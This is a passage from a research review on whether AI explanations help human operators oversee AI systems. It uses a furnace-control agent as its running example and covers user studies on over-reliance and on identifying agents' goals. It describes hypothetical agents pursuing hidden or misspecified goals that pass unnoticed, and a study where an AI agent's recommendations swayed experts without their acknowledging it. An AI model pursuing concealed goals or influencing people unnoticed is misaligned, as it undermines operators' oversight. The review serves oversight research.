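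For the furnace operators, a g of 0.09 would be a gain of just under 2 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a study would need more than 1,900 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. This helps explain why published results conflict, since ordinary studies with 50 or 100 people per group will find a benefit, harm or nothing largely by luck.

Even the pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, using criteria such as whether it explained how it assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies (not distinguishable from zero), 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

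The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but they were so uncertain that the three effects could be equal. Haag suspects that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, and that the type is too coarse a description of this fit. Results varied between studies, although a handful of unusual studies produced most of the variation.

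A plant can draw only limited conclusions from this analysis, which covers only choices between fixed options and leaves out time, workload and learning. It also measures overall accuracy, which did not reveal the problem in the invented table. An average gain close to zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help people accept right advice but also make them fail to notice wrong advice.

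*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a larger and newer meta-analysis. It used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results, which yielded 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53), and the advantage was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation, which seems to contradict Haag. However, people were not randomly assigned to see an explanation or not in this comparison. It compares different studies, and those with explanations may have used different tasks or stronger AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Haag's comparison is better evidence about what explanations add, because the advice is the same and only the explanation differs.

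The other main result of *AutoAnalysis* is that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone). An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, found g = −0.23. People evidently still overrule good advice and accept bad advice often enough to cause this loss. The result does not settle whether a plant should keep an operator in the loop, because the average counts all errors equally, and the operator may be there to catch the rare error that injures someone.

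Explanations have a more dependable effect on trust. A pooled analysis of 90 studies found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. But people's reported trust does not always match their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

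### Where explanations helped

Kraft and colleagues also ran one of the few studies that tested explanations on professionals doing their real work. Eight specialists in sleep medicine each searched about twelve hours of overnight recordings for arousals, brief disturbances of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. Doctors count arousals to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. The work is slow, and experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal.

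The specialists sometimes worked without help, sometimes saw the events an AI had marked, and sometimes saw both the marks and an explanation. The explanation showed the model's confidence at each moment, the threshold it used, and the recording channels that had most influenced it in the minute around each event. The researchers also varied whether the AI's marks were there from the start or appeared only when the specialist reviewed a finished scoring.

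The AI assistance with explanations did best as a review step, where the median score for finding the right events was about 30 percent higher than with assistance without them. Both the explanations and the separate review made the work take longer, and most participants preferred to have the AI's marks from the start. Seven of the eight participants were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

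The study had only eight participants, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The researchers scored the work partly against the same clinical standard that the AI had learned from, and by that standard the AI alone also beat the unaided specialists. Anyone who agreed with the AI more would therefore have scored higher by that standard, whether or not they had good reason to agree. Kraft and colleagues cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations help only where the AI outperforms people working alone. The explained version also combined confidence scores with attributions, so the 30 percent improvement cannot be credited to the attributions.

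Even so, there are two plausible reasons why explanations would work here. First, they made the AI's answer easy to check. A specialist who doubted a mark could look at the signal in the channels that had influenced the model, instead of searching the whole recording. Second, the specialists knew what an arousal looks like, and in the review step they had already formed their own opinion to compare with the AI's answer.

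An explanation can help an operator without persuading her of anything, by making a check cheap enough to be worth doing. Suppose one in 100 of the furnace agent's recommendations is wrong, and accepting a wrong one costs €20,000. A check that always catches the error is then worth €200 on average. If checking means comparing 20 sensors for two minutes while production waits, at a cost of €300, a sensible operator will skip it. If the explanation shows that the forecast rests on the roof sensor, and the neighbouring readings are on the same screen, the check may take ten seconds and cost €25, which makes it worth doing. *Is That Clear?* cites experimental support for this reasoning: people relied less on wrong advice when the researchers made checking it more worthwhile.

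An explanation can also help by supplying information that people lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts. In one, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations hardly helped. The reanalysis attributes this to the explanations containing almost no information about the right answer that people did not already have. People can recognise "terrible" as a negative word without having it highlighted, but few know which words indicate a fake review.

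This suggests that explanations are most useful to people who know enough to check them but can still learn from them. Research on doctors fits this pattern. Kraft and colleagues report a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. In another study, by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the image, which they could check themselves, than when explanations compared the image with typical cases. A new operator and one with twenty years on the same furnace may therefore need different panels, and tests on one will not predict the results for the other.

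### Explanations written by language models

Many newer systems give explanations in fluent sentences, and people like them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts from seven explanation methods, with or without a language model's written interpretation. The text increased how well participants felt they understood in all seven scenarios, with the largest increase in one about product defects. It also increased trust in all seven, and the increase was significant in six. But both measures were self-reported, and in Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's sense of understanding was almost unrelated to their accuracy unless the explanation was perfect.

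Studies that measured decisions are less encouraging. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, asked 228 people to screen 48 proposals. According to an earlier report on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), 72 of them were experts. Some participants worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, both groups with AI followed the recommendations, but those who read the reasons followed them more, especially recommendations to reject. Some of those rejections were wrong, so the group with explanations threw out more good ideas. Perhaps a well-written list of faults is harder to dismiss than praise. In a control room, the same tendency could lead operators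 to accept an unnecessary shutdown more readily than a risky continuation, though the unnecessary shutdown would be the safer error.

A confidence estimate may help people catch an AI model's mistakes better than a written explanation does. In experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people who read a language model's explanation caught 16.2 percent of its mistakes, while those who saw only its estimated chance of being right caught 37.5 percent. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". The revised version reports that the differences among the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and concludes that no single kind works best everywhere. The gap is large enough to test again, but it does not yet justify replacing explanations with percentages. A confidence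 figure would also fail in the case of the drifted roof sensor, because a model given a false reading can be very confident in a false forecast.

Sources look more promising. *Is That Clear?* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject the wrong ones. A source gives the reader something outside the model to check the answer against. For the furnace, the equivalent would be a link to the raw readings and the date of each sensor's last calibration. In the study, both explanations and sources also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

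People's confidence in their own answers also affects how much they rely on advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave an answer and then received advice from a language model. Without feedback on whether the advice was right, 89 percent of those who had been unsure changed their minds, as did 44 percent of those who had been confident. Reliance fell to about the level of chance only among confident participants who also received feedback that the model kept getting things wrong. An operator often gets no such feedback. If she cuts the power on the agent's advice and the furnace doesn't overheat, she never learns whether it would have overheated otherwise.

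Even experts can be swayed by an AI's recommendation when there is no single right answer to check it against. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, a branch of statistics, a dataset to analyse with an AI agent. At four points in the analysis, two options were defensible, and the agent made the best honest case for one chosen at random. The practitioners chose that option 86 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the agent had no influence. The trial randomised the agent's preference but not its arguments, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the recommendation alone. Neither option was wrong, so this was not over-reliance in the usual sense.

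The participants' accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. An accident investigator who interviewed operators after a failure could easily miss the system's part in the decision.

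## Whether observers can tell what an agent is pursuing

Most of the experiments described so far explained single outputs, such as one house price or one marked event in a sleep recording. The furnace agent sets the power every minute, and the operator supervising it also needs to know what the settings together are meant to achieve. If the agent is wearing out the furnace lining to melt more metal, each setting may still have a reasonable explanation.

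### One action can serve several goals

Suppose the agent cuts the power from 12 to 11 megawatts. The operator considers four possible goals: saving electricity, protecting the lining, keeping the temperature steady and finishing the melt on time. In tonight's conditions, agents with these goals would make the cut with probabilities of 90, 90, 80 and 40 percent. If she thought the four goals equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent is saving electricity is now

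0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 30%

Protecting the lining is just as likely. Even an observer who reasoned perfectly would be right only 30 percent of the time, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. The observer would learn far more when the goals call for different actions. For example, when electricity is cheap and the lining is hot, an agent that saves electricity has little reason to cut the power, but one that protects the lining does.

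Gyevnar and Towers describe a soldier in a simple game who moves north to protect a villager from a skeleton. A soldier trained only to kill skeletons could make the same move.

Few early user studies tested whether people could tell what an agent was pursuing. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested whether people could match saliency maps to scenes from Pac-Man and predict the next move. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), saliency maps helped non-experts notice that an agent playing Breakout relied on green "hint" pixels. About two thirds named the ball as the agent's main source of information before they saw the maps, and about two thirds named the hint pixels afterwards. An engineer reviewing the furnace agent could discover in the same way that it depends on one roof sensor, but would not learn what it uses the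 sensor for.

Researchers also read too much into saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined 46 published claims about game-playing agents, all based on these maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

The most direct test is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, by Towers, Du and colleagues. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase, and eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time. The researchers trained one agent on each of four reward functions:

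- one point for each dot eaten
- one point for each energy pill and each ghost eaten
- half a point for every time step survived
- minus half a point for every time step survived, which rewards losing a life quickly

Each of the 100 participants saw moments from the game with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the list. Two of the four explanation methods covered more than the agent's next action. One played a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation during training, and the other used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The other two covered only the next action, with either a sentence describing it or a saliency map.

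| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers per method, guessing would produce about 100 correct answers, with a standard error of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 8.7. The videos led to 213 correct answers, 13 standard errors above chance. The description of the next action led to 115, which could easily be luck, and the saliency maps led to 91, slightly fewer than expected from guessing.

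The reward method's 140 correct answers are 4.6 standard errors above chance, but most of that success came from one goal. Participants recognised the agent trained to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time, and it was the only agent that expected negative rewards. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30 percent. A participant who understood only the minus sign could rule out losing a life whenever the rewards were positive, then guess among the remaining three goals and be right 33 percent of the time. The 30 percent is therefore no evidence that participants could tell these three goals apart.

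The standard error also assumes independent answers, but each participant gave four per method. If some people understood the reward charts and others did not, correct answers would cluster in the same people, and the true uncertainty would be larger. At 35 percent accuracy, if answers were independent, about 18 people would get none right and about 13 would get three or four right. The actual numbers were 13 and 9, so there is no sign of clustering.

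Five people answered each of a method's 80 questions, and their answers to the same question may still be correlated. In the worst case, if all five always agreed, each method would have only 80 independent results. The reward method would then have 28 correct answers against 20 expected by chance, a difference of about two standard errors. For the three harder goals, it would have 18 against 15, a difference of less than one standard error. The videos would still be almost six standard errors above chance, so their advantage is solid, at least for these four agents.

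The videos were still an unreliable guide to the agents' goals. For the agent trained to lose a life, 45 of 100 answers were correct, 28 were that it was after energy pills and ghosts, and 21 were that it was trying to survive, the opposite of its goal. Observers recognised the agent that ate dots only 40.5 percent of the time, and more people mistook it for the one that hunted ghosts than got it right.

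Participants who read only a description of the next action seem to have relied on their expectations. They chose survival in 144 of 400 answers, though it was correct in only 100. They identified the surviving agent's goal 46.5 percent of the time, and their preference for that answer explains about half of the margin above chance. Their accuracy for the other three goals averaged 23 percent. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat than trying to die. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

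The methods differed in more than whether they looked ahead, so these results don't establish that explanations should look ahead. The best method was a video, and the others were text or still images. A video also shows the agent's behaviour directly, so people might have done equally well by watching the agent play for a while. That would be useful to know in a plant, because recordings are easy to make.

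### Confidence and ease of use

Participants were confident or very confident in 55 percent of their answers about the next-action descriptions, but only 28 percent of those confident answers were correct. Of the 48 answers given with the most confidence, 21 percent were correct. For videos, however, accuracy rose from 31 percent for unconfident answers to 60 percent for very confident ones. As in Baer and colleagues' experiment with coloured bands, people judged their own understanding best when the explanation was good.

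Participants rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the videos for understanding, but their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. They rated the reward charts lowest for ease and understanding, even though their accuracy with the charts was second highest.

### Splitting the reward into parts

A reward chart tells people more if it separates the kinds of reward. This method, called reward decomposition, shows how much of each kind the agent expects from each possible action. For the furnace agent, the figures might be:

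| Expected reward | 12 megawatts | 11 megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal melted | +9.0 | +7.5 |
| Electricity | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Overheating | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | +5.5 | +4.8 |

The agent chooses 12 megawatts because that setting has the higher total. It predicts more overheating there, but the penalty is too small to affect the choice. If the penalty were five times as large and nothing else changed, the total would be 3.5 for 12 megawatts and 4.4 for 11, so the agent would choose 11. An engineer could spot the badly set penalty from this table, whereas a feature attribution would only show how much the roof temperature mattered.

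*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested such reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. An agent in a simple strategy game chose which of four objects to attack. Participants predicted each of its 14 choices, then saw what it did, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither, depending on their group. At the end they described how the agent decided, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005).

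The reward bars seem to have revealed more about the goal. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Better evidence is that all eight people who noticed a flaw in the agent had seen the bars. The flaw was that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy.

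At three of the decisions, people who saw both explanations predicted the agent's choice least accurately, and people who saw neither predicted it most accurately. The group with both also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined (17 times versus 10), although it had eight minutes for most decisions. An operator with only twenty seconds to decide could not study two such displays.

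Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to compare an agent's priorities in pairs, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. They analysed answers from 127 people for a motorway simulation and 159 for Pac-Man. Reward decomposition significantly improved accuracy in both, but similar priorities remained hard to distinguish. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Even the group that saw reward bars for selected moments ranked these two correctly only 55 percent of the time, and the groups that saw only videos did so 18 to 26 percent of the time. As with the Ms. Pac-Man agents, better accuracy did not come with higher confidence or satisfaction.

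The study also shows why reading the reward function is not enough to tell what an agent is pursuing. Under the game's ordinary rewards, a Pac-Man agent concentrates on normal dots, even though each one earns the least, because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues had to watch several full games to learn what their own agents preferred. For the furnace agent, a small reward collected every minute might likewise outweigh a large penalty that it expects to incur rarely.

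Their method requires engineers to build the separate estimates into the agent during training. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates part of the work by having a language model rewrite a reward function's code to return a separate value for each physical objective. An error in the rewritten code would make the chart wrong, so an engineer should check that these values still add up to the original reward.

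### Counterfactual images and key moments

Other methods suit agents that engineers have already trained. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) creates counterfactuals by altering images from Pac-Man so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, if the agent takes a detour but would go straight ahead without the ghost in its path, it is probably avoiding the ghost. The researchers trained three agents, one focused on ordinary ghosts, one on edible ghosts and one on power pills, and asked 81 people which objects mattered most to each. The average score was 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with counterfactuals from an older method and 1.65 with those from GANterfactual-RL.

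The improvement from 0.8 to 1.65 was significant, although only about half of the new method's images changed the agent's action in tests. But participants with counterfactuals were no better at choosing which agent to use for a high score or a long game. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of Pac-Man. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating ghosts than an agent that survives longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most.

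In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 32 people judged whether a Pac-Man agent was trained to eat food or hunt a ghost. They did better when shown key situations the agent was heading for than when shown rules for its actions (p = 0.01). They also called more than 25 percent of the rule-based explanations unclear, compared with under 5 percent of those based on key situations. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021), most participants said that a summary of a whole run made the agent's goals easier to understand than explanations of each step, but the study recorded only their opinions, not their accuracy.

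### Whether the agent will stay safe

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 270 participants directly about the safety of an agent that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Participants answered three questions: what the agent would do in a risky situation, which aim it was acting on (reaching the target, avoiding danger or responding to the attack), and whether it would arrive safely. They answered for an agent with no safety mechanism and for one with a mechanism that could correct risky actions.

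| Explanation | Correct, no safety mechanism | Correct, with safety mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward and risk at single moments | 48% | 69% |
| Diagram of the agent's overall behaviour | 60% | 74% |
| Diagram with expected reward and risk (xSRL) | 60% | 77% |

The diagrams appear to have helped. Adding reward and risk to them made no difference for the unprotected agent. For the protected agent, the difference was under 4 points, about one standard error even if all the answers were independent. The averages combine the three questions, so they do not show how often people identified the agent's motive. For two of the three safety mechanisms in the study, xSRL labelled each action as a "safety decision" or a "task decision", so some participants could read the motive off the diagram.

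Accuracy was lowest for the unprotected agent, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The diagrams predicted the protected agents' actual actions only 32 to 34 percent of the time, so someone could understand a diagram perfectly and still be wrong about the agent.

Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one with a safety mechanism and one without. When shown reward and risk at single moments, only 40 percent chose correctly for one of the mechanisms, below the 50 percent expected by chance. With the plain diagram, 83 percent did. Shefin and colleagues attribute the diagrams' good results to showing how the run ended, which an operator does not yet know when she has to judge the agent.

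### The goals that observers supply

People also infer an agent's goals when they are given no explanation. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through the ice. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward contained no term for safety. The mistake is understandable because an agent that falls in never reaches the exit, so avoiding holes to earn the reward looks the same from the outside as caring about safety.

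The researchers then showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and one pushing a box of medication across a table towards a patient. This time they explained the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand. The medication robot earned reward for moving the box closer to its target and a large bonus for delivering it. Some participants still named safety as one of its goals, for example to "safely place it across the table for the patient". Others mentioned accuracy, speed or control.

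Hilpert and colleagues do not report how many people made this inference, and their questions encouraged such answers by asking what goals the robot had. A few people still said that it seemed to have none. The study therefore shows that observers sometimes add their own priorities to an agent's, even when they know its rewards, but not how often they do so.

A large penalty for one kind of failure can make an agent look safe to an observer who checks only for that failure, even if the agent fails more often in other ways. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping between logs. One agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200. In 2,000 test games it never died there, because it never entered the river. It stayed near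 the road, where cars killed it 3,604 times, compared with 1,051 times for the best agent.

The researchers analysed answers from 77 people who had watched short video summaries. These people did not identify that the agent's main difficulty was getting onto the logs, and tended to think it needed practice everywhere. For the other agents, summaries of only the good or only the bad moments gave people a wrong idea of an agent's abilities, while a mixture of common and rare situations worked better. Operators may therefore get the wrong impression of the furnace agent if a supplier demonstrates it with a video of its best melts.

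### An operator who assumes shared priorities

Suppose the furnace agent always reduces the power before the metal reaches 1,630 °C. An operator who sees this every night concludes that the agent is protecting the lining, as intended. But the agent may have learned only to avoid the alarm, which interrupts melting and reduces its reward. If a worn lining needs temperatures below 1,600 °C, the agent has no reason to keep the metal that cool. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the lining wears down, so months of good operation would make the operator more confident without testing her assumption. She might then pay less attention to the lining, even though nobody else is watching it.

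Engineers can test the assumption in a simulator before the agent runs the furnace. They can create situations in which production conflicts with protecting the furnace, such as a rush order when the lining is worn, and record what the agent does. Reward bars for the same situations would show whether lining wear counts at all. Operators could then watch the recordings, including those in which the agent handled the conflict badly.

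The evidence for showing operators such recordings comes from games, and an agent running a furnace could be harder or easier to judge. The Ms. Pac-Man agents were designed to have distinct goals, whereas a plant's managers and its agent are more likely to value the same things in different proportions, a kind of difference that people in the driving simulation often missed. But operators know their process far better than most participants knew the games. They might notice a strange power setting at once, or be quicker to find a sensible reason for it.

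Participants also spent only minutes with each agent, while an operator may work with the same one for years. The operator would see rare situations that short videos leave out, but would also have other equipment to watch and little time to work out the agent's goals. No participant in these studies was asked to take control from the agent, so it remains unknown whether an operator who correctly identified a dangerous goal would intervene in time.

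## Whether stating the goal and the circumstances helps observers

An operator who has to guess the furnace agent's goal may guess wrong, so engineers could tell her the goal. They could also tell her which readings led to a power cut, or what the agent did beforehand. Researchers have tested several kinds of added information, but usually in combinations that make it hard to tell which one helped.

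### Four kinds of context

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a household robot whose user has asked it to move dirty cups from a kitchen table to the dishwasher. The robot is standing nearer to the cups, so the user expects it to fetch them first, but it drives to the dishwasher and opens the door. An explanation of this action could include four kinds of context. The table gives an example of each, next to the matching example for a power cut on the furnace.

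| Kind of context | The robot opens the dishwasher | The agent cuts the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Its task is to load the used cups. | Its task is to melt the metal on time without damaging the lining. |
| Circumstances | The door is shut, and the robot cannot open it while holding cups. | The roof sensor reads 40 degrees above its neighbours. |
| Preceding steps | It has just driven to the dishwasher. | It has held the power at 12 megawatts for ten minutes. |
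| Projected outcome | Once the door is open, the cups can go straight in. | The metal should stay below 1,630 °C. |

Whether the goal or the circumstances are useful to state depends on what the person already knows. The user gave the order herself, so she learns nothing new from the goal, but she may not have considered that the robot's gripper is full. A housemate who has just walked in may need both. At the furnace, the operator could discover from the circumstances that a sensor has drifted. From the goal, the operator could learn that the agent prioritizes output over protecting the lining, provided that the stated goal is the one the agent really pursues.

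### Finding the cause of a failure

The best experimental support is for circumstances, and it comes from tests in which people diagnose a robot that has stopped. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a robot that carries objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons. The carton might be too far away, for example, or hidden from the camera. Participants diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more with the explanation for their group:

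- no explanation
- the failed action (the robot could not find the object)
- the failed action and the circumstances (the object is hidden from view)
- the failed action and the preceding step (the robot had finished scanning the objects around it)
- all three

The researchers dropped ten people who had made no mistakes in the first round, leaving 70, or 13 to 15 per group. They measured how much each person improved at naming the cause and at choosing a remedy. People who read about the circumstances improved more at naming the cause than either people with no explanation (p = 0.001) or people whose explanation left out the circumstances (p = 0.014). Those who read about the preceding step also improved more than people with no explanation (p = 0.003).

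The test of causes partly measured reading, because explanations that gave the circumstances, such as "the object is hidden from view", stated the cause that participants had to name. Choosing a remedy was a fairer test, since no explanation mentioned one. People who read about the circumstances also did better on this test than people with no explanation (p = 0.007), but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over explanations without circumstances. The evidence that describing the preceding step helps is weaker, because about half of the people who read about that step had also read about the circumstances.

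For faults inside the robot, which were not visible in the pictures, explanations with all three parts were clearly better than no explanation (p = 0.002). A drifted furnace sensor is also an internal fault that observers cannot see.

Das and colleagues wrote those sentences by hand, which a plant could not do for every event. They then trained a neural network to write them from the robot's internal data. After training only on kitchens, ten versions of the network produced the right sentence an average of 82 percent of the time in simulated offices. In a second study with 41 people, the best version's sentences helped participants name causes, and their effect did not differ significantly from that of the handwritten ones. But with only 12 to 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it does not show that the two kinds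 of sentences worked equally well.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed people a picture of an agent's circumstances. The agent, trained by reward, makes coffee in a simple game world. The recipes are fictional and use ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely on what they knew about kitchens. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and an action. The researchers added a second network, trained on the same records in reverse order, that predicts the previous state from the current one. When a user names the action she expected, the first network predicts the state that action would have led to. The second then works back from that state to the surroundings in which the agent would have chosen the action.

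In the study, 70 people watched the agent fail in four kitchens that the researchers had altered after training, for example by moving or blocking an ingredient. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw, beside each snapshot, a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Those with the extra pictures were right 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for the others. They took no longer and reported less mental effort. They also reported more trust, although they had only seen the agent fail.

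The improvement is large, but the task suited the method. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen so that any alteration would confuse it. The picture of what the agent expected therefore closely resembled the original kitchen, and participants could look for the difference. An agent with more varied training might act correctly in many different surroundings, and one picture could not show them all. Even so, the idea could help with the drifted roof sensor. A screen could show the actual readings beside the readings at which the agent would have kept the power at 12 megawatts. The roof sensor would stand out, so the operator would know to check it.

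Participants in both studies knew the robot's task from the start, so the results do not show how much that knowledge helped them.

### Agents that store their goals

A belief-desire-intention agent is a program that stores its information about the world (beliefs), its goals (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). Software explains an action by looking up the entries that led to it. The goal given in the explanation is therefore the one the program acts on, which engineers cannot assume for an agent trained by reward.

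Wang and colleagues asked 33 students and academics to read about surprising actions by such a robot and rate six explanations of each, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| The action alone | 1.53 |
| The goal | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| A long account of current beliefs | 3.88 |
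| A long account of current intentions | 3.34 |

The low ratings for goal explanations in this table are weak evidence against displaying goals. Each scenario began with a description of the robot's task, so the goal explanation only repeated what participants had just read. The ratings also measure preferences rather than performance, since participants did not have to predict the robot's next action or find a fault.

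Participants mostly wanted an explanation when the robot surprised them. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise roughly tripled the odds that they wanted one. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that the robot keep a list of the actions a user expects after each step and explain only actions that are not on the list. This would spare a busy operator many messages, but it would fail in the case of the drifted roof sensor. The operator expects a power cut when the roof reads too hot, so she would get no explanation.

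*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared explanations with no explanation. Winikoff's software explains an agent's actions by its goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to fetch coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. This needs only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

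Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who read about three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. About a third got full explanations, a third contrastive ones and a third none. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less inclined to believe that the system had acted correctly than people given none (p = 0.010 and 0.012).

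Winikoff treats the systems as trustworthy, so this loss of confidence was not a justified response to bad decisions. It may have happened because the full explanations were too long or complicated. People trusted both the robot and the drone more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Yet when participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the full ones in the two scenarios where these had lowered confidence.

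The finding of lower confidence is tentative. If Winikoff corrected the p-values only for comparing three groups, a further correction for testing six scenarios would raise both above 0.05. The study included no wrong decisions, so it cannot show whether a full explanation would have helped people notice one.

A contrastive explanation can also fail to address what the user wants to know. In one pancake scenario, the explanation covered why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake but omitted that the pancake was ready to turn, so it didn't help anyone wondering why the robot acted at that moment. Winikoff suggests letting users name the alternative they have in mind. A furnace operator who has time could then ask why the agent chose 11 megawatts instead of 12.

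### When the goal is the person's own

Agents also have to work out or follow goals that people set. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) reports an experiment with 279 analysed participants. Each participant steered a worker to one of four stations, while an AI "fetcher" inferred the station from the worker's movements and brought the matching tool. One group always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could look this up, and a third could not see it. The display made no measurable difference to the number of steps (p = 0.97) or to satisfaction (p = 0.11).

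About half of those who always saw the display commented that they had deliberately steered the fetcher, but this did not make the pair faster. Perhaps they could already tell from the fetcher's movements what it had inferred. Amitai and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which people trusted agents or robots more when these communicated their own intentions, but performance did not improve significantly.

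In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task, in which a researcher gives an AI agent a question and returns to a large amount of finished work. Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals. The agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each and left about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. Atlas displays the run as a tree, with the research goal at its root and branches that show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why. Each participant reviewed one run with Atlas and the other with an ordinary chat window and file viewer.

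Participants felt they understood the agent's decisions much better with Atlas (a median rating of 6.0, compared with 3.8). Their sense of how the work connected to their goal improved less, with nine of the 14 rating Atlas higher and five rating both systems the same. The ordinary log contained the same choices, but Atlas made them easier to find. A plant could have the same problem with the automatic event records that the AI Act requires. These may contain everything an operator needs at the start of her shift, but in a form she has no time to read.

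These results are all self-reported. The researchers did not test whether participants had understood the decisions correctly or could spot a run that had departed from the goal. Some participants found the two systems equally useful for judging whether the findings answered their question, because they had to read the final documents either way.

### The SAT model

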